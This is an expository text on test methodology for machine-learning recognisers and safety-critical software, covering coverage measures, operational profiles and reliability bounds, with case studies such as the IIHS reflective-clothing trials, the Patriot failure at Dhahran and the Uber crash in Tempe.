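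### A factor nobody listed: reflective clothing

Road workers wear reflective strips so that drivers can see them at night. A tester might assume that the strips also help a car's camera. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested that assumption on automatic emergency braking, which is supposed to stop a car before it hits a pedestrian.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes the trials. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road at right angles. They used four outfits: black clothing, black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket with black trousers, and white clothing. The crossing had no street lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends. The Subaru Forester avoided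 the dummy in every run but one. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. With low beams, those two cars reduced their speed by these averages:

| Car | Lighting at the crossing | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
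| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the strips under any lighting. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night-time test, but the dummies in that test always wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the test couldn't have exposed the problem.

Clothing and lighting also interact. On an unlit road, the CR-V's speed reduction was 0% for every outfit, so a tester who changed only the clothes there would have concluded that clothes make no difference. A tester who changed only the lighting, with the dummy in black, would have seen the car slow more with each increase in light. Neither would have learned that a reflective jacket cancels the benefit of the lighting, or that the car slows more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20.

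Only three models were tested, and the Forester's results show that not all such systems have the weakness. The cause is unknown. David Kidd, who led the study, said that moving strips help drivers recognise a person by the pattern of movement but probably confounded the cars' sensors. The strips were on black clothing, whereas real safety gear is usually bright orange or yellow. The motoring organisation AAA later tested the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance workers. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports night-time effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. So the problem isn't limited to the outfits IIHS chose, even though night-time avoidance in AAA's tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

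A hazard analysis that started from the people most likely to be standing on a dark road could have put clothing on the list. Road workers and ambulance crews are an obvious group, and their most visible feature is reflective clothing. The same reasoning applies to the vehicle recogniser. Soldiers sometimes tie bright cloth panels to a vehicle so that friendly pilots recognise it. People see these panels easily, but their effect on the software is unknown until somebody tests it.

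### How often each condition occurs

Once the classes are defined, testers need to estimate what share of the field trucks falls in each. Weather records show how many hours of rain or snow a region has, mission logs show when drones fly, and earlier deployments show how many trucks the drones encounter. The following record for the vehicle recogniser is invented. It assumes that someone has established the true number of trucks, for instance by searching the full video afterwards and comparing it with ground reports.

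| Condition class | Flight hours | Trucks per hour | Trucks present | Share of trucks | Trucks the system reported | Share of reported trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 50% | 980 | 57% |
| Haze or rain | 625 | 0.8 | 500 | 25% | 450 | 26% |
| Night | 750 | 0.4 | 300 | 15% | 210 | 12% |
| Snow | 500 | 0.4 | 200 | 10% | 80 | 5% |
| All | 2,875 | | 2,000 | 100% | 1,720 | 100% |

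Weighting each class by its share of trucks gives the field miss rate of 14.0%. If the tester weighted the classes by flight hours instead, night and snow would count for too much, and the estimate would be 21.1%.

A more dangerous mistake is to take the shares from the system's own reports. The recogniser misses 60% of the trucks in snow, so snow appears half as common in its log as it is. Weighting by the reported trucks gives a miss rate of 10.2%. Conditions in which the system misses more trucks are more underrepresented in its log, so they count for too little in the estimate. Only a record that doesn't depend on the recogniser can correct this.

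Logs from an older system also omit the conditions in which that system couldn't operate. If the old drone couldn't fly when ice formed on its wings, its log has no records of trucks in icing weather, although the new drone may encounter them every week.

A profile also goes out of date when people find new uses for a system. The Department of Defense guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit static targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles. A frequency table for the original task would have shown moving targets at zero. Testers should record the task, region and dates behind each profile so that later users can tell whether it still applies.

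### Estimating what is still missing

ISO 34503 accepts that no description of an operating domain will cover everything that happens in the real one. A log can show roughly how much is still to come. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a log holds N encounters, and n₁ of them show a combination that occurs nowhere else in the log, then:

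chance that the next encounter shows a new combination ≈ n₁ / N

If 30 of the 2,000 logged trucks appeared in a combination of conditions seen only once, the estimated chance that the next truck will appear in a new combination is 30 / 2,000, or 1.5%. This is the chance that a truck picked at random from the log has a combination shared by none of the other 1,999. The next truck in the field is in almost the same position as the picked truck, so its combination has about the same chance of being new.

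This puts a rough limit on the harm from new combinations. If the recogniser missed every truck in a new combination and 14% of all the others, its field miss rate would be 15.3%. The number of combinations still unseen could be small or in the thousands, because even thousands of combinations can make up only 1.5% of future encounters if each is very rare.

The result depends on how finely the tester describes the encounters. With only the four broad classes, every class appears many times, so n₁ is zero and the estimate is that nothing new will turn up. The seven factors produce more combinations, and more of them occur only once. A factor that nobody records has no effect on the estimate. If a log of pedestrians leaves out clothing, a worker in reflective strips has the same entry as any other adult on a dark road. To find missing factors, analysts have to review the recorded images, note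 anything unusual about each encounter, and include those notes in the count.

The trucks must also be separate draws from the same mix of conditions, and trucks in a convoy are not. If twenty trucks drive together under a type of net that appears nowhere else, the log records that combination twenty times, so n₁ doesn't include it, even though it came from a single encounter. Counting each convoy once is safer. The environment must also stay stable. A log from May to September, however long, is of little use for predicting January conditions, and an estimate of 1.5% would be far too low for the first week of snow.

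An opponent deliberately breaks the assumption that conditions will occur as often as they did in the log. The National Academies point out that an adversary may alter the surroundings to make an AI component misclassify an object, without access to the software. Suppose an army learns that the vehicle recogniser fails on trucks under a new kind of net, and puts that net on a third of its trucks. A third of the next encounters will then show a combination that isn't in the log, rather than 1.5%. A longer log wouldn't help, because the opponent chooses the net for its effect on the recogniser, however rarely it appeared before. A team that plays the opponent can look for such weaknesses directly. The tester can then report the miss rate under each deception separately instead of averaging it into a field rate, because the opponent controls how often each deception occurs.

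## Measuring how much of the list a test covers

Once testers have a list of conditions, they can measure how much of it a test set contains. The Department of Defense guidebook defines coverage as the range of input conditions, including combinations of conditions, under which people understand the system. The guidebook expects billions or trillions of combinations, so no test set can include them all, and testers have to choose a small part. The guidebook warns that testers who choose only ideal conditions or simple baseline scenarios will overestimate what the system can do.

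Software engineers also use "coverage" for the share of a program's code that runs during a test. In *Assured Autonomy*, Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that life-critical aviation software has to meet a strict version of this measure, which engineers can't apply to neural networks. A network does much the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of a truck on a sunny day may run nearly every line of its code.

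Some researchers measure neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's internal units that at least one test image activates. Kuhn calls this an indirect measure with an unclear relation to accuracy. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, object that it doesn't correspond to meaningful changes in the image, such as blur or brightness. A tester can't tell from 95% neuron coverage whether any image showed snow.

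Code coverage also can't reveal missing code. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, give the example of a robot car with no instructions for overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. A tester could run every line of the car's code without including such a vehicle in a test. Checking the car against its written requirements wouldn't reveal the omission either if the requirements don't mention wide vehicles.

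### Counting levels, pairs and triples

Testers can measure the surroundings directly by counting combinations of factor levels. *t*-way coverage, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it for data sets, is:

t-way coverage = (valid combinations of t levels that appear in the test set) / (all valid combinations of t levels)

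Each level in a combination belongs to a different factor. The tester counts single levels when t = 1, pairs when t = 2, and triples when t = 3.

Three factors with two levels each, such as light (day, night), ground (bare, snow) and view (oblique, vertical), have six levels in total. Two factors can be chosen in three ways, and each choice gives four pairs of levels, so there are 12 pairs. There are eight triples.

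| Tests | Levels covered | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| day-bare-oblique, night-snow-vertical | 6 of 6 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| day-bare-oblique, day-snow-vertical, night-bare-vertical, night-snow-oblique | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |

The two-test set includes every level, but snow appears only at night and is viewed only from above. Neither test can show whether low sun on snow blinds the camera. If the system misses the truck on the snowy night, the tester can't tell whether the dark, the snow or the viewing angle caused the miss.

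The vehicle recogniser's seven factors have 22 levels, which form 205 possible pairs and 1,047 possible triples. Its lab test used only clear, hazy and rainy days. Even if the lab images included everything that such days allow, they would cover this much:

| What the tester counts | Possible | In the lab test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single levels | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Pairs | 205 | 136 | 66% |
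| Triples | 1,047 | 557 | 53% |
| Combinations of all seven factors | 2,160 | 405 | 19% |

All four percentages describe the same images, so a coverage figure cannot be interpreted without its value of t. The missing conditions, night and snow, cause most of the field misses, but none of the percentages reflects this.

An average over all pairs can also hide a badly covered pair of factors. The lab test covers every possible pair of load and concealment values, but only three of the 12 pairs of light and weather values. In a four-variable example from Kuhn's slides, four tests cover 19 of 24 pairs of values, or 79%, and the worst-covered two variables still reach 50%. A tester should report the vehicle recogniser's worst figure, 25%, next to the 66%.

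### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every t-way combination at least once. Such sets can be small because a single test covers many combinations at once. Ten factors with two levels each have 1,024 full combinations and 180 pairs. One test covers 45 of the pairs, and six tests are enough to cover all 180.

In the first of the six tests, every factor is at its first level. Across the other five, each factor is at its second level in exactly three tests, with a different set of three for each factor. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each of the ten factors. Any two of these sets share at least one test, so any two factors are both at their second level in at least one test. Each set also contains a test that the other lacks, which covers the two mixed pairs. The first test covers the remaining pair, with both factors at their first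 level.

About 13 tests can cover all triples of the ten factors. Lanus and Freeman (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that if the number of levels stays the same, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Adding levels increases the number of tests more than adding factors does. The vehicle recogniser needs at least 16 tests to cover all pairs, because its four kinds of weather and four kinds of ground form 16 pairs. Covering all triples takes at least 48 tests, because each of those 16 pairs must be tested at three viewing angles.

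A programmer can run any test in the array, but field testers can't control conditions such as snowfall, so they more often start from images they already have, count the combinations, and look for the missing ones. Simos, Kleine and colleagues discuss this problem in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, for an existing set of 7,489 tests not designed as a covering array. The number of tests alone doesn't establish whether such a set covers all pairs or all triples.

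### How many factors a failure needs

Covering all pairs is useful only if pairs are enough to trigger most failures. NIST researchers examined recorded failures in several kinds of software and found that one or two factors caused most of them, with progressively fewer needing three or more. They argue that if no failure needs more than t factors, testing all t-way combinations is "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing".

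About 40% of a web server's failures came from a single value, such as a file name that was too long. Another 30% needed two factors, and almost 90% needed no more than three. In six studies that Kuhn summarises, including one of 15 years of medical-device recalls, the most complex failures involved four to six factors. In one of the six, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, researchers had planted the errors. Kuhn says the evidence is not conclusive.

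Another weakness of failure records is that they contain only failures that somebody noticed and managed to explain. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, by Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, suggests that bugs that are hard to reproduce involve more interacting factors. These bugs are also the most likely to go unrecorded or undiagnosed, so the true share of complex failures may be higher than in the records.

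Perception failures can also depend on combinations of conditions. Kuhn quotes one account of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two factors. Another attributes a failure to see lane markings and pedestrians to rain, the direction of the sun and the shifting angle of the car. In the IIHS trials, the effect of a pedestrian's clothing depended on the street lighting.

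But a single test of a combination can miss a weakness in a learned recogniser. A programming error usually causes a failure whenever the triggering values come together, so one test exposes it. The vehicle recogniser misses 60% of trucks in snow, so it has a 40% chance of passing a single snow test. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that a model also learns from repeated examples, so a combination that appears once in the training data may have no effect on it. They therefore measured how often each combination appeared, rather than only whether it did.

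Their pilot study used several older machine-learning methods on one public data set. An uneven spread of combinations sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Adding more data didn't always remove the effect, and standard methods for ranking the importance of features failed to predict which imbalances would matter. So a developer can't assume that equal numbers of every combination will give the best model.

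Arif and colleagues tested whether results for one or two changes to an input predict the results for three or four. They used four image tasks, including traffic-sign recognition and object detection for driverless cars, and one language task. Each image change, such as blur, brightness or zoom, had six severity levels, including "none", so combining three changes gave 216 settings. The researchers measured accuracy in the 91 settings with no more than two changes, then trained a statistical model on those results to predict accuracy in the other 125.

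If the changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracy after each one would give the accuracy after all of them. A recogniser that stays right on 90% of images after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third would be right on 50.4% after all three. The statistical model allowed for departures from this rule. Arif and colleagues report that its overall error was below 7% for three and four changes. Where all three changes were at least moderately severe, the largest error for any task was 10.9 percentage points.

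This is the best recent support for concentrating on low-order combinations in learned perception, but it comes with conditions that a covering array doesn't meet. Each setting needed hundreds or thousands of examples, not one. The changes were digital, which made them easier to control than real fog or snow. A ten-point error also matters a great deal when the buyer needs a miss rate below 5%. The combined effect of severe changes was harder to predict for traffic signs and handwritten digits.

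### Comparing training, test and field data

A tester can also compare two data sets with each other instead of with the full list. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for this, called set difference combinatorial coverage. For data sets A and B:

share of B that is new = (t-way combinations in B but not in A) / (all t-way combinations in B)

The result is 0 if A contains every combination in B, and 1 if A contains none of them. Swapping A and B usually changes the result.

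Testers can use the measure to compare the field, the training data and the test data. The model may do badly on field combinations that are missing from the training data, and testers won't find out how it does on those missing from the test data. If nearly every combination in the test data also appears in the training data, a good score is weak evidence that the model will work in new conditions. This is usually the case when testers shuffle one image collection and split it into training and test data. For the vehicle recogniser, if the field contains all 205 pairs, the lab test misses 69 of them, or 34%.

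In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues applied the measure to 32,000 small satellite images from California. A network had to decide whether each image showed an aeroplane. The images came with almost no information about the conditions, so the researchers calculated 12 properties from the pixels, such as the average red value and the variation in brightness, and divided each into three levels. They then counted pairs made up of one property level and one answer, "plane" or "no plane". There are 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

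| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, of 72 | 60 | 67 |
| Pairs absent from the other region's images | 1 | 8 |

A network trained on southern images scored 98% on held-out southern images but 92.2% on northern ones. A network trained on northern images had no such drop on southern ones. The southern set had almost twice as many images but lacked 12% of the northern pairs, while the northern set lacked only 2% of the southern pairs. The difference in coverage fits this result better than the difference in the number of images does. But the comparison involves only two regions, and many other differences between them could have produced the same pattern.

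Ahamed and colleagues then added some northern images to the southern training set. They chose these images either at random or because the images contained a combination of three to five levels that was missing from the south. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs on the remaining northern images.

| Northern images added | Chosen for missing combinations | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
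| 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 240 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 758 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

Targeted choice beat random choice every time, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. Part of that advantage may come from an easier test, because the researchers took the chosen images out of the test set. Targeted choice removes the unfamiliar images, which are probably the harder ones, while random choice leaves most of them in. A fixed northern test set that neither method could draw from would have let the researchers separate the effect of better training from that of an easier test.

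The measure also depends on which properties the tester records. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) examined which properties affected model performance on RarePlanes, another set of satellite images of aircraft. They removed one combination at a time from the training data while keeping the size of the training set the same, trained a new model from scratch, and compared its results on images with and without that combination. Landscape type, hour of the day and image resolution affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and viewing angle had no detectable effect on either.

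The evidence was strongest for landscape, with p-values below 0.001. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. The p-value for season's effect on recall was 0.038, which is weak evidence when researchers examine five factors and several outcomes. The results also don't justify dropping viewing angle from the list for other systems, because a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there is no effect, and viewing angle had a very large effect on the radar networks that Shaya tested.

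Other evidence on the measure is mixed. Lanus and Freeman report that on a modified set of handwritten digits, accuracy was higher for test images whose combinations all appeared in training. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) reports that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the data set, and proposes processing the data first to separate the classes more clearly. A tester should therefore treat a missing combination as a reason to collect images, without assuming that the system will fail there.

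### A simulated car and seven planted faults

Few researchers have checked the seemingly obvious idea that a more varied test should find more faults. Hawkins and Alexander did so using situation coverage, the share of possible situations that a test set contains. They built a simulated car that had to find a target on a small road network without hitting anything, leaving the road or needlessly crossing the centre line. They planted faults in its software, such as one that halved the distance at which it could see road markings.

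Three distances described each situation: from the starting point to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Each distance had six levels, which gave 216 possible cells. The coverage method generated 20,000 random maps but ran only those that filled an empty cell. The comparison method ran every random map it generated and used the same amount of computing time. The researchers repeated the experiment five times.

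| Average over five repetitions | Coverage method | Random method |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, of 216 | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
| Planted faults found, of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults revealed by an average map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | about 27% | about 20% |

The coverage method filled more than twice as many cells but found no additional faults. In further runs, with coverage between 38% and 68%, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found faults.

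Hawkins and Alexander recognise that their experiment was a poor test of the idea. The car's software had so many faults that about a third of runs included an accident even without a planted fault. The researchers therefore used only the seven of their 20 planted faults that were easy to trigger, and testing on random maps already found those well. A fault that needs several unusual conditions together would be a fairer test, but detecting it reliably would require more mature software.

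The coverage method had its largest advantage, 16 percentage points, on two faults that appeared only while the car was overtaking. It also produced maps with longer drives, which gave the car more chances to overtake. Making all the drives longer might have produced the same gain. Increasing coverage won't necessarily reveal more faults, because the gain depends on whether the chosen factors are related to the failures.

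### Choosing the tests

Besides using covering arrays, a tester can draw cases at random from the operational profile, so that each condition appears about as often as it does in use. A tester can also run a designed experiment, changing factors in a planned pattern and repeating each setting to measure how much each factor changes the result. The guidebook recommends designed experiments as part of a set of statistical methods that Department of Defense regulations require, and suggests running tests in sequence so that early results guide later ones.

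| Method | What it finds | What it costs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering array | faults that appear whenever certain listed levels come together | few tests, but each needs a specific mix of conditions | how often the system fails in use |
| Random sample from the profile | the overall field failure rate, and common failures | many easy, repetitive cases, and a reliable record of field conditions | performance in rare conditions that the sample leaves out |
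| Designed experiment | which factors change the failure rate, and by how much | repeated runs at every chosen setting | effects of factors that nobody varied |

If the tester of the vehicle recogniser draws 200 trucks at random from the field, about 100 will appear on clear days and 20 in snow, and the share of misses will be close to 14%, apart from sampling error. But a combination of conditions that occurs for one truck in 200 has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. If that combination is a pair, a covering array for pairs would include it.

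The covering array would greatly overstate the failure rate. If a test included all 2,160 combinations equally often, 44% of its trucks would be in snow and only 6% would appear on clear days. At its miss rates for each class, the recogniser would miss 39% of the trucks, almost three times the field rate. Weighting the classes by their field shares would correct this.

Designed experiments have a different trap, which the four tests of light, ground and view illustrate. Suppose some other recogniser misses 10% of trucks in general but 50% when it looks straight down at snow, by day or by night. A tester runs many trucks through each of the four settings:

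| Setting | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| day, bare, oblique | 10% |
| day, snow, vertical | 50% |
| night, bare, vertical | 10% |
| night, snow, oblique | 10% |

Light has no effect on the miss rate, but daylight appears to add 20 points because the two daytime settings average 30% and the two night settings 10%. This difference arises because the only tested setting with snow seen from above happened to be in daylight. Testing more trucks in the same four settings would only make the tester more confident of the wrong answer. Running all eight settings would correct it, because day and night would then both average 20%.

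Testers often combine these methods according to cost. They can run a covering array or a large experiment in simulation and save field trials for the conditions that look uncertain. The guidebook advises this because testers learn little from a test when they already know that the system will fail or succeed easily. This approach is good for finding a system's limits, but it would bias an estimate of the field failure rate. Testers who need both should keep the random sample separate from the tests they chose for their difficulty.

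### Full coverage and a wrong failure rate

Testers calculate coverage from the conditions in a test set, not from the results, so a recogniser that missed every truck would have the same coverage as one that found them all. Passing one test in each combination of conditions also reveals little about how well a recogniser performs there, because one that misses 30% of trucks in some combination will still pass a single test there 70% of the time.

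The vehicle recogniser's lab test shows that a complete count can be misleading. Its images cover at most 136 of the 205 pairs, and the missing pairs all involve dusk, night, falling snow or snow cover. Adding eleven well-chosen images would supply all 69 missing pairs and complete the count. Seven would show trucks in snow, and four would show trucks at dusk or night without snow.

If the developer added these eleven images to 1,000 lab images, pair coverage would rise from 66% to 100%. The recogniser would miss about five of the new trucks, raising the reported miss rate from 2.8% to 3.3%, but users would still experience a miss rate of 14.0%. The developer would need many more than seven trucks to measure the miss rate in snow.

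## Software faults that appear only under field conditions

Some software faults depend on circumstances that no test image shows, such as how long the computer has been running or how hot it is. A fault is a defect in the software or its design. A trigger is the set of circumstances in which the fault produces a wrong result, and a failure is the wrong result itself. In the vehicle recogniser, the fault might be code that never releases the memory used for each image. The trigger is a flight long enough to fill the memory, and the failure is that the program stops reporting trucks. The fault is latent until someone notices it, which may take years if the trigger never occurs in testing.

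### How a fault survives testing

Suppose a fault causes failures at random, at an average rate of r per hour of testing. In a very short interval of d hours, the chance that it causes no failure is 1 − rd. To stay hidden for t hours, it has to get through t/d such intervals in a row. As the intervals get shorter, the chance of this approaches:

chance that the fault survives t hours = e^(−rt)

The vehicle recogniser could have two faults that each cause 0.01 failures an hour when their triggers are present. The second fault is triggered only when the processor is hot, and the lab is always cool.

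| | Fault at any temperature | Fault in heat only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour in the lab | 0.01 | 0 |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 lab hours | 0.005% | 100% |
| Failures per field hour if nobody fixes it, with 20% hot hours | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The developer almost certainly finds and fixes the first fault. The second causes one failure every 500 field hours, and testing in cool conditions would never reveal it. A drone that flies ten hours a day would fail this way about once every 50 days, and a fleet of 50 such drones would have about one failure a day.

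Testing can therefore find a fault only during hours when its trigger can occur. A thousand ordinary field hours include 200 hot ones, so the heat fault has a 14% chance of going undetected. Testing for a thousand hours in a heated chamber reduces that chance to 0.005%. A 95% chance of finding the fault requires about 300 hot hours, or 1,500 ordinary field hours.

### A bound on the remaining failure rate

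Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, used the survival formula to limit how often software can still fail after testing. They assumed that developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault with a high failure rate is then unlikely to remain, and one with a very low rate may remain but does little harm. The expected harm from one fault is its failure rate multiplied by its chance of surviving, r × e^(−rt). After 1,000 hours of testing, this gives:

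| Failures per hour while the fault is present | Chance of surviving 1,000 hours | Expected failures per hour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.0000005 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00009 |

The worst case is a fault with a rate of 1/t, where the slope of r × e^(−rt) is zero. Putting r = 1/t into the expression gives 1/(et), so no fault can contribute more than that. For N faults:

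expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(et)

Ten initial faults and 1,000 hours give an upper bound of 0.0037 failures an hour, or one failure in about 270 hours. To calculate this bound, the developer needs an estimate of how many faults the software had at the start, but no failure data. That estimate may be little more than a guess based on the length of the program, and doubling it doubles the bound.

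The bound is usually pessimistic, because software would reach it only if all its faults had the same failure rate and the testing time matched that rate. If the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the true rate is about a quarter of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the formula against an experiment with 31 known faults, and most times between failures were longer than the formula's minimum.

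The formula rests on three assumptions: fixing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others, developers correct every fault at its first failure, and the mix of inputs stays the same. Breaking the second assumption has a limited effect. If developers need three failures to diagnose each fault, the bound triples. But if the mix of inputs changes, the bound can fail altogether. Suppose the vehicle recogniser has ten faults that appear only in heat, each with the rates given above. After 1,000 cool hours, the formula gives a bound of 0.0037 failures an hour, but users experience an average of 0.02, more than five times as many, and 0.1 during hot hours. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that when software enters a new part of its input space, its testing time there is effectively zero. The bound holds again after long use in the new conditions, provided that developers keep fixing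 the faults users find.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated how much the bound on the failure rate can change when the operational profile changes. One of his examples is a program with a shared opening and two branches of equal length. In testing, 99% of runs take the first branch and 1% take the second. In use, the runs divide equally, so the second branch runs 50 times as often and the bound for the whole program rises 17-fold. For the ten faults above, that would raise the bound from 0.0037 to about 0.063 failures an hour. If the tester had divided the runs equally, no later change in the split would have raised the bound.

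This correction works only for branches that ran at least once in testing, because it divides by the number of times the branch ran. It also assumes that a fault's failure rate rises in proportion to how often its code runs. Heat faults break that assumption because the same code runs just as often on a cool day. Neural networks also break it because they perform much the same arithmetic on every image.

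### Why in-house tests miss faults

Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, examined why real faults had escaped testing. They looked through 567 bug reports from users of three extensions to Eclipse (a program for writing software), the OpenOffice office suite and Nuxeo, which manages web content. They studied in detail 119 reports that described the failure well enough. In their judgement, better testing could have caught 30% of the faults, and the other 70% were hard or impossible to reveal in-house. They gave four reasons:

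| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Too many combinations to test | text in brackets disappears when a user changes a paragraph in one particular font to bold italics |
| A case missing from the software's documentation | an extension fails on folders whose names end in a space |
| Undocumented behaviour of the surroundings | an extension fails under heavy load because another program reorders its operations |
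| Conditions that testers can't create in-house | an extension ignores code that uses a language feature released later |

The number of combinations was by far the most common reason, and only two faults fell into the last group. Of the 83 faults that were hard to reveal, 78% depended on something in the user's environment, most often a file, a database or the operating system. *Field Testing of Software Applications* (Gazzola, 2017) gives 79% for the same collection of reports.

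In 53% of the 83 cases, the software kept running and gave no sign that anything was wrong, as happens when a recogniser misses a truck. Once the software was in a vulnerable state, users could usually cause the failure with three actions or fewer. Reaching that state may therefore be harder than finding the right inputs, which is a reason to run tests that fill the disk, heat the processor or leave the program running for days.

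The 70% is a share of only the faults that escaped testing, and the researchers assigned the reasons by hand after learning what each fault was. Desktop and web programs also differ from drones and cars. Only 5% of the failures involved timing, but Gazzola and colleagues expect timing failures to be more common in software built into machines and the conditions to be harder for testers to reproduce.

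### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot air defence battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the failure to a clock error that grew the longer the system ran.

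When a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the missile would appear next and then processed signals only from that region, known as the range gate. The prediction used the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. The clock therefore lost just under a millionth of a second every second, and the loss accumulated until somebody restarted the system.

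| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A shift of 55 metres was 20% of the gate. Army officials said that the system couldn't track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by two and a half times its own width. These shifts assume a target moving at 2,000 metres a second. At GAO's rounded figure of 3,750 mph for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still put the target far outside the gate.

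The same fault was nearly harmless in the use the designers had planned. They built the Patriot to shoot down aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 mph and to move every few hours. After four hours, the prediction for such an aircraft would be off by about 9 metres. With a gate of the same size, the system would have to run continuously for about 60 hours before it lost the aircraft. In the Gulf, the targets were faster and the batteries stayed in fixed positions, so target speed and running time both exceeded the designers' assumptions.

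Total test hours are a poor indicator of whether testing would reveal such a fault. A tester could run the system for 125 periods of eight hours, 1,000 hours in all, and never see a shift of more than 55 metres. Ten runs of 100 hours also total 1,000 hours, but 80% of that time comes after the first 20 hours of a run.

On 11 February, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift in the radar's range gate after eight hours of running. Officials thought the Israeli practice was unusual and assumed that other users didn't run their systems for so long. They changed the software but didn't calculate when the system would stop tracking. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50%, enough to lose a target, after 20 hours. A message on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without giving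 a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Switching the system off and on again would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds.

### The test car in Tempe

An event on the road can also trigger such a fault. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in its *Highway Accident Report*.

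The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The system gave each object a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of that class. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's records:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
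|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

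The woman was walking steadily across the road. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her sideways movement, so it kept treating her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

By the time the software predicted a collision, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. A car travelling at 44 mph needs roughly 40 metres to stop within those limits, so a correct prediction two to three seconds before the impact would have been enough. After its late prediction, the software held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent sudden stops after false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because it wasn't designed to brake hard if that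 would only soften a crash. The safety driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

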